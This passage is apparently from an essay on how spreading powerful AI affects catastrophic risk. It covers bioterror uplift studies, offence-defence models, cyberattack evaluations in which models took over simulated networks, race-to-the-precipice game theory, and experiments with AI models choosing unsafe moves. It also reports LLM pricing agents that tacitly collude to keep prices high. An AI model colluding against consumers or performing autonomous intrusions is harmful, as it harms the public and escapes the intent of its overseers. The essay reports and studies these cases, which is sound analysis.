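So far *p* has been fixed, but AI might raise it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The people most likely to want to kill at random usually lack the skill and patience.

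There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly two decades. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei believes that even they could not have done so. He fears that AI will guide an ordinary person through the process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

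Suppose, for illustration, that among a billion adults, one in 100,000 would like to kill on this scale and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, one person has both. If skilled people tend to be less murderous, there may be nobody. Now suppose that AI gives the skill to one adult in 100 without making anyone more malicious. A hundred people then have both the wish and the skill.

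Amodei thinks the best objection is that hardly anyone would carry out a biological attack, even if they could. Most disturbed people might lack the patience for months of careful work. A disease could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei replies that terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers can be very patient, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk of one over several years and across millions of people.

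The reply that "once is enough" is a little too simple, because it is true of any catastrophe with a probability above zero. The risk in a given decade still depends on how many people would see the project through. He doesn't estimate that number, and a few cases spread over decades provide little evidence for an estimate.

Researchers can more easily test whether AI supplies the ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They taught the participants only safety and, before assigning the groups,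 some general chatbot skills. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so these filters cannot explain a poor result.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily explain the difference. The chatbot group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

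The trial was too small to be very reassuring. Its designers had expected success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. Successes were rarer than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots could therefore have made success less likely, had no effect, or more than doubled its likelihood.

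Amodei reports that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested perhaps a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial is compatible with a doubling but makes a tripling look unlikely, at least for novices working in a lab. Anthropic may have measured different skills, so the two results need not conflict.

The trial does bear on the objection about patience. People with chatbots began more of the tasks, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. If AI mainly keeps beginners from giving up early, it could increase the number of serious attempts even while most still fail.

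Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But the participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and the models are now more than a year old, so a real attacker could also get more help from AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

### The case for many defenders

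Altman's answer in the 2015 interview was that if AI makes everyone more capable, that includes the people who want to stop attacks, who far outnumber the attackers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has similarly argued that better-resourced people with good AI will beat the few with bad AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for *defensive acceleration*, deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software and vaccines.

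This argument is stronger than it may sound, because defenders can work in the open, hire specialists, call the police and share what they learn, so one person's repair protects millions of others. An attacker has to hide, and any accomplice might turn informer. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also leave everyone else dependent on those companies for protection. The calculation at the start of this section is biased against wide access, because *n* counts potential attackers while the share of attempts that defenders stop stays the same, even though most new holders would be on the defenders' side.

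If the number of holders grows a hundredfold, though, defenders must cut the share of attempts that get through to a hundredth of what it was to keep the risk the same. Suppose again that each holder has a one in 100,000 chance of attempting a disaster in a given year. With 10,000 holders, and one attempt in ten getting through, the yearly risk is about 1%. With a million holders, defenders can keep it at 1% only if no more than one attempt in a thousand gets through.

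History gives some support to the optimists. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that attackers and defenders have both gained enormously in computing and biology over the past century, without attacks becoming more common relative to the use of the technology. He thinks AI may turn out the same way. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects to his use of a graph of conflict deaths as evidence, because deaths do not measure how easy it is to attack. Nuclear weapons, for example, made attack vastly more destructive, yet the states that own them have mostly avoided fighting each other because each could retaliate. A lone attacker with no territory has much less to fear from retaliation.

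*You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* criticises defensive acceleration, arguing that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, and that a defensive technology such as missile defence can make a conflict more likely. This is a good point about states, since a country safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. It applies less to private attackers, because defences such as better air filters don't make other people feel threatened. The post also accepts that some defensive acceleration is very promising, particularly in biotechnology.

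### Software can reach a point where defenders win

The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing or repairing that harm. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides put in more effort. AI makes this question practical because it can multiply the effort each side puts into searching for software flaws.

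Their model has *N* flaws in a system. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D* of them. The number that the attacker can expect to find and the defender to miss is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

as long as neither side has found them all. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker first gains and then loses.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Usable flaws for the attacker |
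|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more to use. With enough searching, the defender repairs nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker few to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line that a large enough one can fill.

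The number of attackers matters a great deal in the middle of the table, where the defender and each attacker find five of the ten flaws. One attacker finds an average of 2.5 of the flaws that the defender missed, while ten attackers together find almost all of them, or about five. At the bottom of the table, the defender has repaired all ten flaws, so even a million attackers find nothing. In software, more holders could therefore exist without more harm, provided that defenders find and repair every flaw.

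Getting there is harder in practice than in the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear, but programmers add new ones every day, so defenders have to repair flaws faster than programmers create them. After finding a flaw, defenders must also repair it on every machine, and a hospital with old computers may wait years for the repair. However, if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders by leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about.

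AI models quickly became better at cyberattacks in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

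With ten attempts each, the exact success rates are uncertain, but the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is clear. The networks still had no active defenders, so the tests don't measure how well the attacks would work against an active defence. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are also closed models, so the argument about many holders will apply fully only when people can download an equally capable model.

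Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some sceptics think the alarm was excessive, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and was launched without leading to a catastrophe. This counts against the idea that such a model causes a disaster as soon as customers get it. But it covers a short period of supervised use, so it cannot show what would happen with unsupervised copies over several years.

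### In biology one success may be enough

Amodei expects defence to be limited in biology because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get them to huge numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely fast, much of the damage comes first. Nobody can repair human bodies the way a software company repairs machines, by writing a fix once and sending it to millions of them overnight. He is more hopeful about hacking, where defence might keep up with attacks if it gets proper investment, and where attacks are much less likely to kill.

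Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but they listed conditions that together are enough for defence to win in the end. First, full protection at any one point must make an attack there nearly useless. Second, defenders must be able to fully protect every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because defensive missiles get in one another's way long before they provide full coverage. Biology seems to fail it too, at least for now. A vaccine can protect people very well against one disease, but doctors cannot vaccinate everyone against every disease that somebody might design.

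Altman's argument therefore works best for harms that are limited and repairable, such as fraud and most hacking. A bank that loses money to one thief can learn how he did it and stop others who try the same method. With a contagious disease that could kill millions, learning from the first successful attack comes too late for many of the victims. A large majority of good people helps only if it stops nearly every attempt beforehand.

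The most promising defences do not depend on knowing the disease in advance. Amodei mentions early detection, better protective equipment, and cleaning the air with far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light. Clean air makes a building safer from both ordinary flu and a designed virus, however many people could have made the virus. If enough buildings had clean air, biology might become more like software. But people would have to install the lights in schools, offices and trains all over the world, which would take much longer than downloading a model.

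## Why competing developers take less care

The chance *p* that a holder of powerful AI causes a disaster may depend on what the other holders are doing. In Alexander's story, Dr. Amoral skips the tests out of indifference. But Dr. Good might skip some too, reasoning that a half-tested AI under Dr. Good's control is better than an untested one under Dr. Amoral's. So competition can make a developer less careful without changing its values or its opinion of the danger.

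Game theorists study such situations by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of players' choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to test a product for a year or sell it at once. If both test, each earns 5. If both sell at once, faulty products cost them money and each earns 3. If only one tests, it earns 1 while its rival takes most of the market and earns 6.

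Each company earns more by selling at once, whether its rival tests (6 instead of 5) or not (3 instead of 1). The only equilibrium is for both to skip the tests, even though both would earn more if both tested. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can arise even if neither company is greedy or wrong about the risk.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this idea to AI. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and only its level of safety affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

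A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its precautions. If *µ* is 4, dropping them closes only a quarter of the gap.

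Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it and a loss is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team lowers its safety level.

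The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where half of these races end in disaster. At that point, a team would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005 from one more cut, so neither has a reason to go further.

In general, a small cut of size *ε* gains a team *ε* × *se*/*µ* and costs it *ε*/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), provided that *µ* is less than *en*. (Otherwise the teams choose complete safety.)

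With five teams, the risk in this example rises from 50% to 80%. A cut still adds about one percentage point to a team's chance of winning, but the team would win only a fifth of the time without the cut, so it loses only 0.002 from the added danger. Each team has less reason to worry about its own AI because another team will probably win.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. These are the formulas when *µ* is fairly low, meaning cutting corners helps a great deal.

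| Each team knows | Risk of disaster | Applies when |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | *µ* < *en* |
| Only its own | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | *µ* < *e* |

Other formulas take over when *µ* is higher. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the results are as follows.

| Each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 4 | 5 teams, *µ* = 4 |
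|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' takes more risks the weaker it is, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. A strong team can be careful and still hope to win. A race is therefore most dangerous when even the best team is weak.

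When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.2. It would rather have that small chance of success than watch its enemy win, so the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3 before the second team gives up. In general, with a lead of *Δ* and enmity *e*, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

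Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance was the safest condition. In 2013 they also thought it was fairly realistic, since research groups knew their own staff and funding but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers know much more now. The leading companies can see from one another's test scores that the race is close, although each may still be hiding an unreleased model.

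Less enmity makes the race safer. If enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5, with two teams and *µ* at 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero when neither team knows either's capability. It falls from 67% to 56% when each knows only its own capability, and from 67% to 42% when both capabilities are public. So when enmity is moderate, sharing this information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and common aims, and favouring kinds of research in which cutting corners gains little.

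### When an extra team makes the race safer

More teams usually mean more danger in this model, but there is an exception. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 4. The risk is then given by

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ),

which comes to 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams cut corners on safety in these conditions, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. This leaves out that extra rivals also push better teams into cutting corners. With two teams, a team does so if its capability is below 1.5, and with five, if it is below 3. As a result, the winner has cut corners 24% of the time with five teams, compared with 14% with two. But when the winner of five has cut corners, its capability is usually near the top of the risky range, where it needs to cut only a little.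 The average chance of disaster when the winner has cut corners is therefore 17% with five teams, compared with 33% with two.

In this example, the risk is lowest with three or four teams, at about 3%, and rises to 12.5% with seven and 34% with ten. Anyone using this result to argue for more AI developers would also have to show that skill matters far more than haste and that the developers know little about each other.

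### Openness and the leader's margin

If a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, anything that helps its rivals catch up makes it less careful. Bostrom raised this worry in his 2017 paper on openness. A developer that is well ahead can slow down at the end and spend the time on safety. If it has published its code and scientific results, its rivals will be closer, and it may be unable to win if it uses a safety method that delays or weakens the product.

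In the version of the race where everything is public and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% risk of disaster. If publication cuts its lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. Alexander objected to openness because a careless person might download the plans. Bostrom's objection applies even if every reader is responsible, because a careful leader whose lead has shrunk can no longer wait without risking losing the race.

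Bostrom objected to some kinds of openness, but he thought that publishing safety methods and being open about goals were probably good. A published safety method can make it easier for every developer to take care, including those who would never have paid to invent it.

How much openness matters also depends on how close the race already is. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months, so if their developers were the leader's only rivals, the leader would have about that long for extra tests. But some rivals with closed models are probably closer, in which case the leader has little advantage left to lose by publishing its methods. Publishing would still help developers further behind, and it might make winning the race less valuable, since a company that gives away its methods has less to monopolise.

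### Races with an uncertain winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves more luck. A smaller team might try a better method, or a stronger one might waste a year on a bad idea. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied races between states in which a lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and they found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

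Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut corners to get ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of this work, found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and states that can see their rival is far ahead or behind become much more careful. States that know only their own strength have to allow for a rival close behind, so they keep taking risks.

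The development of the atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can keep a race going. Emery and colleagues note that some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. But Emery and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war, so the race cannot have been the only reason for taking them.

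Their draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters. A company that comes third still has an AI that can do harm. The more the danger depends on the losers, the worse the race becomes. One reason is that the losers tend to be the weaker developers, who cut more corners. The other is that each developer bears less of the responsibility for the overall risk and is tempted to leave safety to the others, much as countries do with carbon emissions. Assuming that the losers' carelessness matters too is probably more realistic when AI is in many private hands, and it makes the exception in which five teams are safer than two even less reassuring.

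The risk also depends on how the developer in second place reacts to being behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If hostility is only moderate, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. Emery and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this model, a wider gap between the two sides lowered the risk of disaster when hostility was low but raised it when hostility was high. A large lead may therefore not be enough to make a race safe, because a state far behind a bitter enemy may decide that a dangerous technology is its best remaining chance.

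### When a safety rule would help

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, concluded that requiring all competing developers to be careful could be useful, useless or harmful, depending on the risk. They used *evolutionary game theory*, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of working out an equilibrium.

In the model, developers meet in pairs and race through a number of steps towards a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but has a probability *r* of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others begin safely and then copy their rival's last move.

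When the prize is close, it outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe developers also share it, and they get it *v* times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *r*. Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe if

*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

With *v* at 1.5, this means a risk above 33%.

But developers copy the behaviour that pays best for an individual. Suppose half of a developer's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. If the developer is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of a quarter. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize or half of it, an average of three quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Safety pays better only if

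*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*),

which is a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off safe but become unsafe anyway.

| Risk of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What they end up doing | Effect on them of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

When more than two developers compete in each race, a rule helps over a wider range of risks. The upper boundary of that range rises because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who beats the rest.

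The results are different if the prize is a long way off. Income from ordinary products then matters more than the prize, and safe behaviour spreads without a rule requiring it. Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk in such a race is low, it would be better to encourage developers to take more risk.

That conclusion depends on how Han and colleagues define "social welfare", which is the average benefit to the developers in the race. They also tried spreading the setback among all the competitors, which did not change the results for a short race, but their calculation leaves out everyone outside the race. A 20% chance of bankruptcy may be a reasonable bet for a company. If the danger is a pandemic instead, the same odds are terrible for everybody else, even if the company would come out ahead on average. Their warning about harmful rules is therefore more useful for failures that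 mostly hurt the company itself than for the disasters that worry Amodei or Bostrom.

### Racing for a prize that nobody should want

Heads of AI companies sometimes warn that their technology could kill everyone, yet they spend billions on building it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation in which these warnings can be sincere. In the paper's model, companies racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

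They also find a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, a company that achieves AGI can expect to benefit. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

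Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it, every company loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A company with no rivals would stay out, for a payoff of 0. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, staying out is worth −20, because the company faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Two companies with equal chances of winning would each expect −16. Neither would do better by leaving alone, although both would be better off if neither had started.

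The companies in this example have a selfish reason to want a rule that stops them all. A company that calls for regulation of its whole industry may just want relief from the pressure to sacrifice safety. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, it need not be acting out of public spirit.

In the model, giving each company more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each has enough to devote to both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous in a crowded market. A government that restricted chips without considering the number of competitors could therefore make matters worse. These results, like those of the other models, depend on the assumptions, and they don't establish whether the AI industry is already past the critical size.

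### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how real people behave in such a race. The experiment uses a game similar to the one in the earlier work, led by Han, on when a safety rule helps.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged about nine rounds. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

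The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. A player who had made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who had made unsafe moves half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected that people's willingness to gamble, which they measured in a separate task, would predict how often they played unsafely. The results supported neither prediction. In the final sample of 338 people, players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time.

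The 10% group played unsafely more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The rules of the game may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had so little effect. Against a rival who always played safe, a single unsafe move won the whole prize. In a game of nine rounds, that move carried a risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group, so people who planned to make few unsafe moves had little reason to be more afraid in the 90% group.

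The results did not support the researchers' predictions, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that players made after the first round. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just made one, which fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. But in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being generally less safe than others, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may just reflect differences between pairs.

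The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely significant in one full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After making an unsafe move, by contrast, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these patterns as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

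Players who are behind in this game might also take risks because a player who is sure to lose earns 1.4 units more in each round by playing unsafely and cannot suffer a setback. In a real AI disaster, the company in last place would be in danger along with everyone else. The experiment shows that many people will risk their own winnings to get ahead, but it does not test whether they would risk other people's lives. Those stakes might make them more careful, or less careful if they expected someone else to take the risk anyway.

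### AI models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), which both of these researchers co-wrote, compared seven AI models with the human players over the first five rounds of the game.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

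Most of the models also played much more uniformly than people, who used nearly every pattern of play the researchers could identify. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, whereas the human players barely responded to the risk.

Instructions made an even bigger difference. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A low score in the table is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave for an owner who told it to win.

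The researchers also ran races among three, four and five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate of unsafe moves rose steadily with the number of competitors. But the payoffs also changed with the number of competitors, so this is a poor test of the claim that more competitors mean more danger.

Pham and colleagues warn that a model can make sensible-looking moves without following the game. They gave a separate test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The seven models in the table did not take this test. Some are far more capable and may have followed the game well, but the results don't show whether they did.

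### Whether safety can sell

In all these races, coming first brings a large prize and taking more care slows a developer down. Neither has to be true of the real industry.

So far, AI has no obvious finish line. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and a company that falls behind for a few months can still earn money and catch up. If progress stays gradual, the industry may look more like Han and colleagues' long race, in which ordinary income matters more than the final prize and safe behaviour spreads by itself. But if developers believe that the first company to automate its own research will leave the rest behind for good, they will race to be first even if they are wrong.

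Care can also make a product better. A bank wants an AI system that follows instructions and does not leak its customers' account details, and it may pay more for one that has passed thorough tests. A developer that works on this kind of safety may therefore gain customers. Finding a serious fault before release can also be quicker than withdrawing the product to repair it.

In the model by Han and colleagues, customers may find out in each round that a product is unsafe. If they do, its maker earns nothing and a safe rival gets the whole market. With the model's values, a safe developer earns more in a round than its unsafe rival if customers find out more than 37.5% of the time. Independent tests, or a duty to report accidents, could therefore make safety more profitable without requiring anyone to be careful.

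Customers push developers hardest to take care when the customers themselves could get hurt. A bank has a strong reason to avoid a system that would lose its money. It has much less reason to pay extra for a system that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, and some customers would prefer a system that refused less. When most of a disaster's victims would be outsiders, a developer has a commercial reason to take care only if it expects to pay for the damage or lose its reputation.

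A good reputation also takes time to become valuable. In Han and colleagues' short race, the chance of being found out makes little difference, because the final prize is worth so much more than the income lost along the way. A company that expects to be selling to the same hospitals in twenty years has much more reason to protect its name than one that thinks a single developer will win everything within two years.

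## What happens when AI systems with rival owners interact

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as setting a shop's prices or booking a flight. As more people own agents, the agents will deal with one another more often. Even if each agent does exactly what its owner asked, the result can be bad for all the owners, or for people who don't own an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the agents' goals and by whether the public would want the agents to cooperate.

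In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In *conflict*, their goals partly differ, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. *Collusion* is cooperation between agents that ought to compete, such as the pricing agents of rival shops.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with simulated cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which, by their description, drivers pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, while models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Each trained model had learned a good rule, so testing either one alone would have revealed no problem.

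Better AI should make miscoordination rarer, because agents with the same goal benefit from telling each other their plans. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as agents improve. Making every agent obey its owner wouldn't prevent this, since the owners want different things.

### Reactions too fast for people to stop

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. Regulators later traced much of this "flash crash" to trading programs reacting to one another.

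An investment firm was using a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of all trading in the contract, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought some of the contracts and then rapidly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the first firm's program sold even faster. The price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

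A chain of reactions like this can be harmless or disastrous depending on how strong each reaction is. If every 100 sales cause other programs to make 50 more, those 50 cause another 25, and so on until the total levels off at 200. If every 100 sales cause 90 more, the total reaches 1,000. If they cause 100 or more, the selling continues until something interrupts it. This can happen even if none of the firms wants a crash, and people may have only seconds to notice it.

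### Prices that rise without an agreement

*Tacit collusion* means sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so, usually because each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement to find a violation, so it may not cover pricing programs that reach the same result by themselves.

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that pricing programs using *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error, could settle above the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own for a while, then returned to the high price. Economists still dispute whether some results of this kind reflect real collusion or programs that stopped experimenting too early. There is also evidence from real markets. Where two German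 petrol stations were each other's only local competition, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Q-learning takes a long time to train, and competitors can exploit it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models, which need no extra training, would also set prices above the competitive level. Two models each ran a firm in a repeated pricing game. Each received all past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, price wars or that the rival was a computer. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level. The paper's August 2026 revision reports the same result for GPT-5.2.

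Small changes in the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the firm should focus on long-run profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also reset some games to an earlier point and replaced a model's notes with notes from other games that advised against starting a price war. Prices then rose substantially, so the notes seem to be partly responsible for the high prices.

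In these main experiments both firms used the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed cheap models from four companies, with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Four firms, each with a unit cost of 1, set prices for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated this 20 times for each of 11 combinations of models. The competitive price is 1.33, while a single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05.

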